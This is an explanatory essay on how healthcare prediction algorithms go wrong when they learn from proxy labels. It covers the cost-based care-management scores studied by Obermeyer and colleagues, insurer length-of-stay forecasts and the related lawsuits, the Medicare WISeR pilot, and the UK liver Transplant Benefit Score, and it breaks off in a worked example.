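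The study covered primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The main sample contained 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White and gave no other race or ethnicity. All were insured, about 71% commercially and the rest through Medicare, the public programme mainly for people over 65.

To measure sickness independently of spending, the researchers counted each patient's active chronic conditions in the year the score was meant to forecast. Among patients with scores at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 conditions, 26.3% more than the White patients' average of 3.8.

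This count depends on diagnoses, so it could understate illness in people who rarely see a doctor. The researchers therefore also compared test results for diabetes, blood pressure, kidney failure, cholesterol and anaemia. At equal scores, Black patients were less healthy on all five. For example, their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, which reflects average blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. From earlier trials and long-term studies, the researchers estimated that gaps of this size imply mortality differences of 7.6% and 30% respectively.

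They then simulated a selection without the disparity by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The Black share of automatically identified patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The 46.5% figure, one of the study's best known, comes from a simulation that used the number of conditions patients turned out to have. A hospital cannot know that number when it fills the places, so the figure is not a forecast of what a better algorithm would achieve. When the researchers trained a model to predict chronic conditions in advance, Black patients made up 26.7% of the 3% of patients it ranked highest.

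### How an accurate cost forecast misranks need

The algorithm predicted cost, its own label, with almost no racial bias. At the median score, later care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. A given score therefore corresponded to about the same future cost in both groups, a property called calibration.

But patients with the same costs were not necessarily equally ill. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than White patients. The gap was still $1,144 when the researchers compared patients with the same specific conditions. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

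Suppose full treatment costs $3,000 a year for each chronic condition. Patients G and H have four conditions each. G lives near the clinic and receives full treatment, while H, who has no car and can't easily leave work, receives half. Patient J has three conditions and receives full treatment.

| Patient | Chronic conditions | Share of needed care received | Yearly spending | Rank by spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
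| G | 4 | 100% | $12,000 | 1st |
| J | 3 | 100% | $9,000 | 2nd |
| H | 4 | 50% | $6,000 | 3rd |

If the programme has two places and the model forecasts every bill to the dollar, the places go to G and J. H goes without, despite being as sick as G and sicker than J. Each condition adds only $1,500 to the bill of a patient like H, who would therefore need six conditions to reach J's score of $9,000, while a patient with full access needs three. A more accurate cost forecast can't help H, because the forecast is already exact.

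This is label bias, because each condition corresponds to $3,000 of spending in one group and $1,500 in the other. Leaving race out of the real algorithm did not prevent this bias, because differences in access to care had already affected the bills that the algorithm learned to predict.

Average costs and scores can hide the problem. Black patients in the study had 58% more active conditions than White patients (1.90 against 1.20), but their costs were only 12% higher ($8,442 a year against $7,540). Their average score was also slightly higher, so someone who saw only the costs and scores might conclude that the algorithm favoured Black patients.

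Everyone in the sample was insured, so a lack of insurance cannot explain the lower spending. Obermeyer and colleagues point to transport, jobs and child care, which are greater obstacles for poorer patients, and to distrust and discrimination within the health system. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or White doctors. Patients with a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care. The study's own data do not separate these causes.

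### Training on a different label

Obermeyer and colleagues next trained three models in the same way, changing only the label. One predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost (spending on emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. They tested the models on a third of the data, kept out of training. The table shows the share of each outcome accounted for by the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

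| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on the outcome it was trained to predict. Training on chronic conditions instead of total cost reduced the top group's share of spending by about a quarter, increased its share of illness by about two-fifths, and nearly doubled the proportion of the group who were Black. A developer who compared the models only on cost would have seen the lower share of spending but neither of the gains.

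Doctors had the final say for many patients but did little to correct the ranking. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant. If doctors had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level, the share would have been 26.9%.

The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and found the same bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same risk scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced future cost with an index that combined predictions of cost and health, leaving the rest of the model unchanged, and the excess fell to 7,758.

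That is a reduction of 84%, the figure in the original paper. A summary from Chicago Booth, the business school where one of the researchers worked, gives 86%. Both figures measure how much the gap in sickness between the two groups shrank at the same score. They do not measure how many more Black patients would have received a place, or whether anyone's health would have improved.

The 2019 finding concerns patients who received their scores more than ten years ago. When the study was published, the researchers and the manufacturer planned to include better health measures in a future version of the algorithm, and hoped that other companies would do the same. Their paper does not report its release. The newer studies discussed below, including those from 2025 and 2026, use a synthetic version of the same records, which the researchers released in place of the originals to protect patients'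 privacy. Because these studies test new methods on old data, they cannot show whether the tools hospitals used in 2025 and 2026 still predicted cost.

### The case for using cost

Cost was a reasonable label to try. Insurers already record it for every patient in a single unit, so a developer can use it without collecting new data, while health has no such measure. Cost also rises with illness on average. The care-management programme was partly meant to save money, and the patients with the largest future bills might offer the largest savings.

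The choice was also standard practice. The Society of Actuaries, a professional body for people who calculate insurance risks, compared ten widely used algorithms by how accurately they predicted cost. Non-profit hospitals, universities and government agencies built similar tools.

The programme cannot necessarily reduce a large bill, which weakens the argument about savings. A patient may need an expensive drug every month however often a nurse calls. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, the programmes work mainly by preventing the sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. Avoidable cost is therefore closer to what a hospital could save. The model trained on avoidable cost identified 21.5% of that spending, against 18.7% for the total-cost model, so total cost was probably not the best label even for a hospital whose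 only aim was to save money.

The alternatives also have faults. A count of chronic conditions gives mild and severe conditions the same weight and misses undiagnosed ones. An index that combines cost and health seems a sensible compromise, though someone has to decide how much weight each part receives. A hospital can at least check that decision by comparing test results among patients with equal scores, as the researchers did.

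### How more information can worsen the ranking

A developer who has to keep cost as the label may not be able to improve the ranking by giving the model more data. Engineers often include everything available, an approach known as the "kitchen sink", because they expect useful information to help and the model to ignore the rest. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that this reasoning can fail under label bias.

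Suppose the only input to the model that ranks G, H and J is the number of conditions each patient has. In its training data, half of the patients received full treatment and the other half received half as much, regardless of how many conditions they had, so the model learns an average bill of $2,250 per condition. It forecasts $9,000 for G, $9,000 for H and $6,750 for J. All three forecasts are wrong, but G and H get the places.

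An engineer now adds last year's spending, which shows who receives full treatment. The cost forecasts become perfect, and H loses the place to J. The new data was accurate and relevant to the label, but it reflected access to care rather than medical need.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the proxy, X the information already in the model and Z the new information. The smaller model predicts the average of Y′ among people with the same X, and the larger one predicts the average among people with the same X and Z. Adding Z changes the mean squared error on the true outcome by

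V − 2C

where V is the additional variation in the proxy that Z explains. C is the average covariance, among people with the same X, between the larger model's prediction and the true outcome. V cannot be negative, so new information that changes the predictions helps only if C is positive and large enough.

The formula can be checked on patients with four conditions. Their need is measured by the cost of full treatment, which is $12,000 for both G and H. The smaller model predicts $9,000 for each, an error of $3,000, so its mean squared error is 9 million. The larger model is exactly right for G and $6,000 too low for H, so its mean squared error is 18 million. The increase of 9 million equals V. C is zero because patients with the same number of conditions have the same need in this example, whatever they spent last year.

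Adding data can still help. If patients with higher past bills are also sicker than others with the same number of conditions, C is positive, and adding the bills may improve the ranking. More information also generally helps if the proxy differs from the true outcome only by random noise. The case for leaving a variable out is clearest when, among otherwise similar people, it is associated with a higher value of the proxy and a lower value of the true outcome, or the reverse.

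In a practical test, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used the synthetic version of the hospital data to train two models to predict future cost. The larger model had 150 predictors covering demographics, current health and past spending. The smaller one had only the 128 that described current health. The researchers defined high-need patients as those with at least three chronic diseases in the following year. For every programme size they tried, selecting patients with the smaller model enrolled more high-need patients and more Black patients.

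The test probably favours the smaller model somewhat, since chronic diseases last and current health predicts next year's count well. A hospital that can measure need well enough to compare the two models could usually train on need directly. A hospital that can't measure need that well has to guess whether C is positive. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring the true outcome for a small group of patients, or checking whether the choice of predictors changes under a range of plausible assumptions.

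Adding race to a cost model can also do harm. In *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024) trained a cost model without race on the synthetic data and found that White patients cost more than Black patients with the same score. Someone auditing the model on cost alone might call this unfair to White patients and add race to correct it. When the researchers added race, costs at equal scores became roughly the same, but the gap in chronic conditions grew because the model had become better at predicting that Black patients would receive less care.

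A cost audit could not have revealed this harm. Mhasawade and colleagues detected it by using chronic conditions as a second measure, which they assumed to be unbiased. They leave open how to detect a biased label when no such measure exists.

The programme may also change how well cost reflects need. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) re-analyses the hospital data, comparing enrolled patients with others. Among people without high medical need, cost wrongly suggested high need for 64% of enrolled patients and 37% of those outside the programme. Among people with high need, it missed 13% of enrolled patients and 39% of the others.

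Guerdan and colleagues suggest that closer supervision leads to more treatment and therefore larger bills. If so, a hospital that retrains its model on those bills will give higher scores to people like those already enrolled. The enrolled patients may also have differed from the start, because the hospital selected them partly for high expected costs, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference the programme caused.

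### Patients left out by every good model

Even if an algorithm is trained to predict health instead of spending, there are still more qualified patients than places. *Allocation Multiplicity* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that many different selections can be equally good. There are more than 3.2 million ways to choose 10 people from 25 who all qualify. A ranking picks one of these groups, and a patient may miss out because of a tiny difference in score.

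Jain and colleagues tested whether this would even out if different hospitals used different models. They trained many models on the synthetic data to predict chronic illness, varying the predictors, the training sample and other choices, and kept those that were almost equally accurate. In one set of simulations, 32% of patients qualified by having at least two chronic illnesses in the coming year, and there were places for 25%.

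Any single selection in that setting must leave out at least 7 of every 32 qualified patients, or about 22%. Between 10% and 30% of qualified patients never received a place from any model, depending on how the researchers had varied the models. If the models had disagreed enough, almost every qualified patient would have received a place from at least one of them. Across the main simulations, two models gave the same patient the same answer about 95% of the time, compared with about 75% for two selections drawn at random from all the equally good ones.

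The health label did not remove the racial gap either. All the equally good models still gave Black patients lower predictions than equally sick White patients. Even in the most equal selection any model produced, the chosen Black patients had 1.1 to 1.2 times as many chronic illnesses as the chosen White patients. The researchers could construct equally good selections with a ratio of about 0.9, but only because they knew who would turn out to be ill.

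A hospital doesn't have that knowledge, but it could use a lottery. In the version Jain and colleagues tested, a programme with 100 places gives 75 to the patients with the highest scores and draws the last 25 from the next 50, with better odds for higher scores. In the setting above, the share of selected patients who qualified fell from about 87.7% to 86.9%. The loss was larger in some other settings. With places for half of all patients and 55% qualifying, the share fell from about 90.5% to 88.5%.

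The argument for the lottery is that people with equally strong claims should have equal chances, and small differences in a model's scores are a poor reason to refuse the same person everywhere. This is a good argument when patients are about equally sick. But the study's measure of success counts a patient with two illnesses the same as one with eight, so a lottery could replace a very sick patient with a much healthier one and the measure would show no loss. A lottery also does nothing for someone ranked far below the pool. A hospital should correct the label before it considers a lottery.

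### Training on the allocation itself

Ordinary training rewards a model for forecasting accurately, even for patients whose treatment would not change. Decision-focused learning instead scores the forecasts by the decisions they lead to. Wang and Chen (2026) apply it to the hospital data in *End-to-End Fairness Optimization with Fair Decision-Focused Learning*.

The researchers' model forecasts how much each patient would benefit from a unit of care. An optimiser then divides a limited budget among the patients according to those forecasts. The researchers compare the result with the best possible division under the true benefits. They call the shortfall regret and train the model to reduce it.

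The optimiser gives extra weight to patients who would otherwise benefit little, instead of just maximising total benefit. In the simplest form of the measure, at the setting used for the main results, a patient with benefit u contributes −1/u to the total, so raising one patient's benefit from 1 to 2 counts ten times as much as raising another's from 4 to 5. Wang and Chen use a version that also takes account of whether patients are Black or non-Black.

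With a simple linear model, ordinary training left regret at 19.3% of the best achievable score (in absolute value), and the best decision-focused method reduced it to 13.0%. With a larger neural network, which already forecast benefits more accurately, regret fell only from 13.9% to 12.9%. The advantage of decision-focused training disappeared at settings that gave less extra weight to patients with small benefits.

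In the larger network, training on regret alone also raised the measure of how unequally forecasting errors fell on the two groups, from 21.2 under ordinary training to 71.0. Adding a penalty for that inequality lowered the measure to 27.2 without increasing regret. In the linear model, training on regret alone produced worse allocations than ordinary training did. The method therefore seems most useful when the model is weak and the allocation is sensitive to its errors, and even then it needs other objectives alongside regret.

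The training also still needs a label for benefit, and the hospital data do not record how much any patient would gain from a unit of care. Wang and Chen therefore calculated the "true" benefit from the number of chronic conditions and avoidable medical expenses. If that formula undervalues some patients, a model trained on it will undervalue them too. Wang and Chen list testing on observed outcomes as a next step.

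A lottery near the cut-off could supply some of those outcomes. It would create similar groups of patients inside and outside the programme, and a hospital could compare their health a year later, after adjusting for each patient's odds in the draw. This would directly estimate how much the programme helps, at least for patients near the cut-off. To learn about patients like H, whose low bills put them far down the list, the hospital would have to offer some of them places too.

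## Predicted length of stay in nursing and rehabilitation care

Care-management programmes give some patients extra help, but insurers also decide how long ordinary care continues, and a forecast can affect that decision for patients already receiving care. Post-acute care is the nursing and therapy that people receive after a hospital stay, for example while they learn to walk again after a fracture. They may receive it at home, in a skilled nursing facility, in a rehabilitation hospital or, if they have several serious conditions, in a long-term care hospital. Medicare payments in 2023 averaged $16,000 for a stay in a nursing facility, $24,000 for inpatient rehabilitation and $43,000 for a long-term care hospital, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026).

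More than half of people on Medicare belong to Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the benefits under contract with the government. These insurers usually require prior authorization for expensive care, meaning they must approve it before they will pay. They can also review a stay during it and set a date for payment to end.

nH Predict is a program that forecasts how much post-acute care a patient will need. Its developer, naviHealth, has belonged to UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, since 2020. Patients and families who are suing UnitedHealth describe how it works in their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024). On their account, the program compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with those of similar people in a database of six million patients. It then produces an estimated length of stay and a target discharge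 date. UnitedHealth denies the paragraph that contains this description, without specifying which parts are wrong.

A forecast of length of stay lets a family arrange help at home for the right week and lets a facility plan its beds. But the goal is for patients to leave when they have recovered enough to manage safely, and the forecast date is only a proxy for that.

### Ten patients and one forecast

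In this invented example, ten patients enter a nursing facility with the same diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function. Seven of them need 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 13 and 14 days of care. Patient K needs 20 days, L catches an infection and needs 32, and M has a wound that heals badly and needs 46. Stays like these are right-skewed, meaning that most are fairly short and a few are very long. The mean is 17 days, although seven of the ten patients need 14 or fewer.

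The ten look identical on admission, so a model has to give them all the same forecast. A model trained to minimise the average squared error forecasts the mean, 17 days, while one trained to minimise the average absolute error forecasts the median, 12 days.

| Patient | Days needed | Days paid if payment ends at a forecast of 17 | Days paid if the average stay must match a forecast of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
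| The seven who recover early | 7 to 14 | All | All |
| K | 20 | 17 | 16 |
| L | 32 | 17 | 16 |
| M | 46 | 17 | 16 |
| Average of all ten | 17 | 12.3 | 12 |

The 17-day forecast is exactly right on average, because the ten patients need 170 days in total. Using it to plan beds harms nobody. But if the insurer stops paying on day 17, K, L and M lose 3, 15 and 29 days of covered care, and the days left unused by the seven who recover early are not transferred to them. A manager who checked the average forecast error would still find that it was zero.

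The last column shows a softer rule. The insurer lets individual stays vary but tells staff to keep the average at the forecast of 12 days, so the ten patients can use 120 days between them. The seven who recover early take 72 days. That leaves 48 days, or 16 each, for the three who need 98 in total. The recorded stays average 12 days, matching the forecast, so an auditor who saw only those records would find nothing wrong.

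Both rules make stays more predictable by cutting the longest from 46 days to 17 or 16. They end care early for the patients whose stays were hard to predict, but those patients still take as long to recover as before.

Shortened stays can also corrupt later forecasts. Suppose the insurer ends payment on day 17, the patients still in care leave when payment stops, and engineers retrain the model on the recorded stays. The mean recorded stay is now 12.3 days. If the insurer then uses 12.3 days as the cut-off for ten similar patients, the mean falls again, to about 10.7. The patients need just as much care as before, but the label now records when payment stopped for some and when they recovered for the rest.

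An insurer has reason to question long stays, because a facility that earns money from occupied beds may be slow to discharge a patient who no longer needs to be there. But K, L and M had the same forecast as everyone else, so the forecast can't be used to tell a slow recovery from a needless stay, whereas a doctor can tell by examining M's wound. The insurer could therefore use day 17 as the date for an examination and give families a range, such as "seven in ten patients go home within 14 days, and two in ten need more than a month".

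### The suits against UnitedHealth and Humana

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in a fall in May 2022 and spent several weeks in a nursing facility before he could begin physical therapy. His UnitedHealth plan paid for his care from 1 to 20 July and then stopped, on the grounds that more days were not medically necessary. According to the complaint, his therapists thought he still needed intensive therapy. His family appealed without success and paid between $12,000 and $14,000 a month until he died a year later. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group accepts that it covered his care on those dates and did not pay for his later care, but denies that it wrongly refused care he needed.

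Lokken's estate is the lead plaintiff in the suit, which began in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgement. Citing an investigation by the health news site STAT, they also allege that managers set a target of keeping nursing-facility stays within 1% of the projected days, and disciplined or dismissed staff who departed from the projections. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, published in the newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, attributes the target to naviHealth's internal documents and dates it to 2023. The newsletter is a critic of the insurance industry, and UnitedHealth denies the allegation.

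One per cent of a 17-day stay is about four hours, so the target, if it existed, probably applied to an average over many stays, as in the last column of the table. Staff could then have met it while some patients stayed well beyond their forecasts. The pressure would still have fallen on the long stays, because staff cannot keep recovered patients in bed to bring short stays up to their forecasts.

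UnitedHealth's main defence is that only medical directors decide coverage, and that they follow Medicare's criteria. The company also told The Minnesota Star Tribune, for *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025), that its support staff use the tool to suggest care and to help patients and families plan the next step.

This defence could be true and still not fully answer the families. A medical director could sign every denial while the forecast determined which stays were reviewed and on which day. It would help to know how often payment ended on the projected date compared with the days just before and after, and how often a director approved care well past it.

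Medicare requires insurers to base coverage decisions on the individual patient's circumstances, so the recovery times of nine similar patients can't justify ending M's care, although they may be a good reason to check on M. LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage* reports that the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, the agency that runs Medicare, holds insurers responsible for their contractors' compliance, so an insurer can't avoid the rule by hiring someone else to do the reviews. LeadingAge represents care providers, who have an interest in how much insurers approve.

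The court may never decide whether nH Predict's forecasts were accurate. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim ruled that federal law pre-empted most of the claims, but he let two contract claims continue because the court could resolve them by reading the insurance documents. *AI in insurance coverage decisions* (Chipman and Graham, 2026) explains that the plaintiffs rely on plan materials stating that clinicians would make coverage decisions. UnitedHealth could therefore win or lose regardless of how accurate the forecasts were.

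In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents, largely siding with the plaintiffs on six of seven categories, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The documents include information on how naviHealth built nH Predict and whether it meant the program to replace doctors. The court has not certified a class, which would let the plaintiffs also sue on behalf of other policyholders. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) pointed to a trial no earlier than about December 2027. At a hearing on 1 September, the court extended one deadline and asked the parties to propose changes to others (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026).

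Humana, another naviHealth client, faces a similar suit in Kentucky. In their *Class Action Complaint* (2024), Joanne Barrows and four other plaintiffs challenge Humana's process of using nH Predict and do not ask the court to review any single denial. *Medical AI's cost-benefit dilemma* (Owens and Bettelheim, 2026) describes both suits as current in October 2026 and connects them with the physician Bob Wachter's question of whom a medical AI works for. It says Humana is accused of imposing a standard recovery time on patients who take longer to recover.

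### What the 90% figure measures

Posts about the UnitedHealth case often claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate". The figure comes from the plaintiffs, who allege that over 90% of denials are reversed on appeal. They allege this "upon information and belief", which means they believe it but do not claim to know it first-hand. UnitedHealth denies the allegation and says the number appears to describe the whole Medicare Advantage market. The plaintiffs also allege that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, but their source is a study of Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, which are a different kind of insurance.

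The inspector general of the US health department published better figures in June 2026, in *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (HHS OIG, 2026). The office examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities at 19 insurers in June 2024. The insurers denied 12% of the requests. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of those appealed.

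At these rates, 1,000 denials lead to 180 appeals, of which 171 succeed. If every reversal corrected a mistake, between about 17% and about 99% of the denials were wrong, depending on how many of the 820 unappealed denials were mistaken. It is hard to say where in that range the true figure lies, because people who appeal are not a random sample. Those with strong cases have more reason to appeal, which suggests that the unappealed denials were less often wrong. But a patient who is confused or has no family nearby may not appeal, however strong the case.

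Even 17% isn't a firm minimum. KFF points out that if an insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and being overruled there would hurt the plan's star rating, a published measure of quality. An insurer that expects few appeals may prefer to grant them all. Some appeals may also succeed only because the doctor has added missing records.

UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its appealed nursing-facility denials, according to the Becker's article *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. A rate this high suggests that the company hardly contested appeals, which makes the reversals weaker evidence that each denial was a mistake. The rate is still troubling, because whether a patient received care after a denial depended almost entirely on whether somebody appealed.

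An error rate for nH Predict itself would have to include approved requests as well as denials. Of 1,000 requests for admission, the insurers denied about 120 and later reversed about 21 of those denials, or roughly 2% of all requests. Since the program forecasts days of care, the direct test is to compare its forecasts with the number of days patients needed. This is difficult once payment has stopped, because when a patient goes home early, there is no record of how long full recovery in the facility would have taken.

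Also, the federal figures cover first requests for admission, whereas Lokken's insurer ended a stay it had already approved. LeadingAge reports that facilities submit an average of two to four further requests per stay, and the inspector general did not examine these.

NaviHealth processed half of all the requests and denied 14% of them, compared with 11% when insurers did the work themselves and 9% for other contractors. When naviHealth's denials were appealed, insurers reversed 97% of them. The data are sorted by contractor, so they can't show how much nH Predict contributed, and naviHealth may have handled different patients. The inspector general concluded only that some patients did not at first receive approval for care they needed, and that the denials nobody appealed are a cause for concern. Independent doctors could re-examine a random sample of those denials to find out how many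 were wrong. According to LeadingAge, the office plans an in-depth review of sample case files.

Winning an appeal does not undo all the harm. Appeals took six days on average, and 17% took ten days or more. Darlene Buckner, another plaintiff against UnitedHealth, had open-heart surgery and won her appeal a day after she left hospital. By then she needed a new referral, which delayed her admission to a nursing facility by several more days, and her condition worsened. The plaintiffs' appeals also had more mixed results than a 90% reversal rate would suggest. Glennette Kell won one appeal and lost the next, and Carol Clemens lost every appeal that the complaint describes.

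Insurers and their contractors denied 40% of requests for skilled nursing from people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11% of requests from everyone else, a disparity that the overall denial rate does not show. Some insurers argued that residents could receive occasional nursing and therapy where they lived, or that people with severe cognitive impairment could not participate meaningfully in daily therapy. Either reason may be sound for a particular resident, but an insurer has to establish that for each person.

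The pattern was different for inpatient rehabilitation, where insurers denied 54% of requests and reversed only 43% of the denials that patients appealed, and for long-term care hospitals, where they denied 65% and reversed only 36%. The most expensive care had both the highest denial rate and the lowest rate of success on appeal. KFF had earlier found that Medicare Advantage insurers denied less than 8% of requests across all services.

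A US Senate subcommittee had already reported a similar gap in October 2024. According to KFF, the investigation found that the largest Medicare Advantage insurers denied post-acute requests at substantially higher rates than other requests between 2019 and 2022. Mondaq's *Medicare's New AI Payment Review Model* quotes the subcommittee's accusation that insurers were "substituting judgment about medical necessity with a calculation about financial gain". Denial rates alone cannot prove that motive, because an insurer trying only to prevent waste would also examine expensive care more closely. But they do justify asking insurers for the data, and CMS expects to require more detailed reporting from 2027.

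### Paying reviewers from the spending they avert

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, has rarely required prior authorization. That changed for some treatments in January 2026, when CMS began the six-year Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) pilot in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Six private companies use AI to help review requests for 13 kinds of treatment, including spinal injections for pain and skin substitutes for wounds. CMS pays them a percentage of the savings from claims they deny (HPPR, *As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews, Oklahomans worry*, 2026).

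Medicare has good reason to review care more closely. *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*, in the Financial Express, reports that average spending on a skin substitute rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024. These products accounted for $10.3 billion of the $12.3 billion that traditional Medicare spent on the treatments now under review. Mehmet Oz, who leads CMS, said the aim was to protect patients from unscrupulous doctors.

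The payment depends on the price of the refused treatment, whether or not the patient needed it. If a company's share were 10% (an invented figure), it would earn $2,120 for refusing an average skin substitute and nothing for approving one.

CMS has added several safeguards. The pilot excludes emergencies and treatments where delay would pose a substantial risk, and it leaves Medicare's coverage criteria unchanged. The National Law Review's *Is the WISeR Prior Authorization Pilot Dead or Alive?* (2026) reports that a licensed clinician must give a second opinion before a company issues an AI-based denial. Doctors with a good record of approvals may later become exempt from review. CMS also says it will penalise companies for inappropriate decisions or high appeal rates.

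The penalty for high appeal rates may be weak. In Medicare Advantage, patients did not appeal 82% of nursing-facility denials, and a company would look better on this measure if its patients gave up easily than if they knew their rights. The penalty for inappropriate decisions is more promising if CMS checks denials that nobody appealed.

Critics also worry that busy clinicians will defer to the software instead of acting as a check on it, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*. Cohere Health, the company assigned to Texas, says its technology only automates approvals and never denies care, HEALTH CARE un-covered reports in *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*. Even so, patients whose requests the software didn't approve would have to wait for a person to review them. Federal and company officials estimated that only 62% of requests in Texas succeeded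 at the first attempt, though some of the rest may have been wasteful or incomplete.

The first results appeared in October 2026. Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country, before the pilot and during its first six months. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that spinal injections fell by 15.0% relative to the earlier level, and the other targeted treatments by 19.5%. Treatments that did not require prior authorization showed no significant change, which makes it more likely that the new reviews caused the fall.

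Neprash said they could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Spending data can't settle this, because skipping an injection saves the same amount whether or not the patient needed it. If a study ends in June, a treatment postponed from June to July also looks like a reduction in care.

Some patients have faced delays. Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma, told CBS News that because of the new requirement, he needed two appointments for a spinal injection instead of one and spent ten hours on the road in total (*Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*). Abe Sutton, whose office runs the pilot, said it aimed to reduce inappropriate care "without delaying appropriate care". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued CMS and obtained records that describe late responses and technical failures. Within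 three months of the launch, CMS had asked at least four of the six companies for information or plans to correct such problems. In June the House Appropriations Committee voted to bar CMS from spending federal money on the pilot, but that vote alone did not change the law, and the six states still required prior authorization in the autumn.

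## A five-year horizon in the allocation of donor livers

An insurer that stops paying for care too early can resume paying, but donated livers are scarce, and giving one to a patient usually means withholding it from someone else. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation in the UK, had 781 people on its liver transplant waiting list at the end of March 2025. In August 2023, agediscrimination.info reported that 69 people had died waiting in the previous year.

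Until 2018 the UK offered livers to hospitals by region, and each hospital chose among its own patients according to need. Since then, most adults have been ranked nationally by their Transplant Benefit Score, which estimates how much longer each would live with a transplant than without one. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a web page about the new system, lists two aims, to gain more years of life from donated livers and to reduce deaths on the waiting list. The aims conflict when one patient is close to death and another has more years to gain. The score counts survival for only five years, which tends to favour the patient who is closer to death.

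### From a forecast to an offer

The score is the difference between two forecasts, M1 and M2:

Transplant Benefit Score = M2 − M1

M1 is the number of days a patient can expect to live during the next five years without a transplant. M2 is the number of days the same patient can expect to live during the five years after receiving the liver on offer. For both, a statistical model estimates the patient's chance of being alive on each day, and the program adds up those chances. A 90% chance of being alive on day 400 adds 0.9 of a day. The sum stops at day 1,826, the end of the fifth year, so later days add nothing, even for a patient likely to live another forty years.

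The current version uses 16 facts about the patient and 6 about the donor, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025). The patient facts include age, type of liver disease, kidney support and several blood tests. For people with liver cancer, the model also uses the size and number of tumours. The donor facts include age, diabetes and cause of death, so a patient's score can change from one liver to the next. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* notes that the original version used 21 facts about the patient and 7 about the donor.

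Before using the ranking, NHS Blood and Transplant offers a liver to patients it classes as super-urgent, then to certain other priority cases, including people who need more than one organ. If surgeons can split the liver, part of it may go to a child or a small adult. For the remaining adults, the program makes a random draw. One time in ten it offers the liver, in order of waiting time, to people with "variant syndromes", which the British Liver Trust describes as problems that still require a transplant but have lower priority. Otherwise it uses the score.

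The program then excludes patients whose weight differs from the donor's by more than 20 kilograms, applies rules on blood groups and sorts the rest. The hospital treating the first patient has 45 minutes to respond to the offer. If it declines, the offer passes to the next patient. Once hospitals have declined for seven named patients because of a problem with the donor or the organ, NHS Blood and Transplant offers the liver to all centres at once.

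The score applies only to livers from donors declared dead by brain-stem criteria. When a donor is declared dead after the heart stops, the liver goes to a hospital, which chooses the recipient. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* counts 6,623 transplants between March 2018 and September 2025. Of these, 2,389 came from offers to patients named by the score, so the score directly determined the recipient in a little over a third of cases.

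### A younger and an older patient

N and P are two invented patients. N is 30 and can expect to live 6 more years without a transplant or 35 with one. P is 65 and can expect to live 1 more year without a transplant or 12 with one. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that each patient's yearly risk of death stays constant. A patient who can expect m more years will then live an average of m × (1 − e^(−T/m)) years within the next T years.

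| | N, aged 30 | P, aged 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected years without a transplant, first five years only | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Expected years with a transplant, first five years only | 4.7 | 4.1 |
| Gain over 5 years | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| Gain over 10 years | 3.8 | 5.8 |
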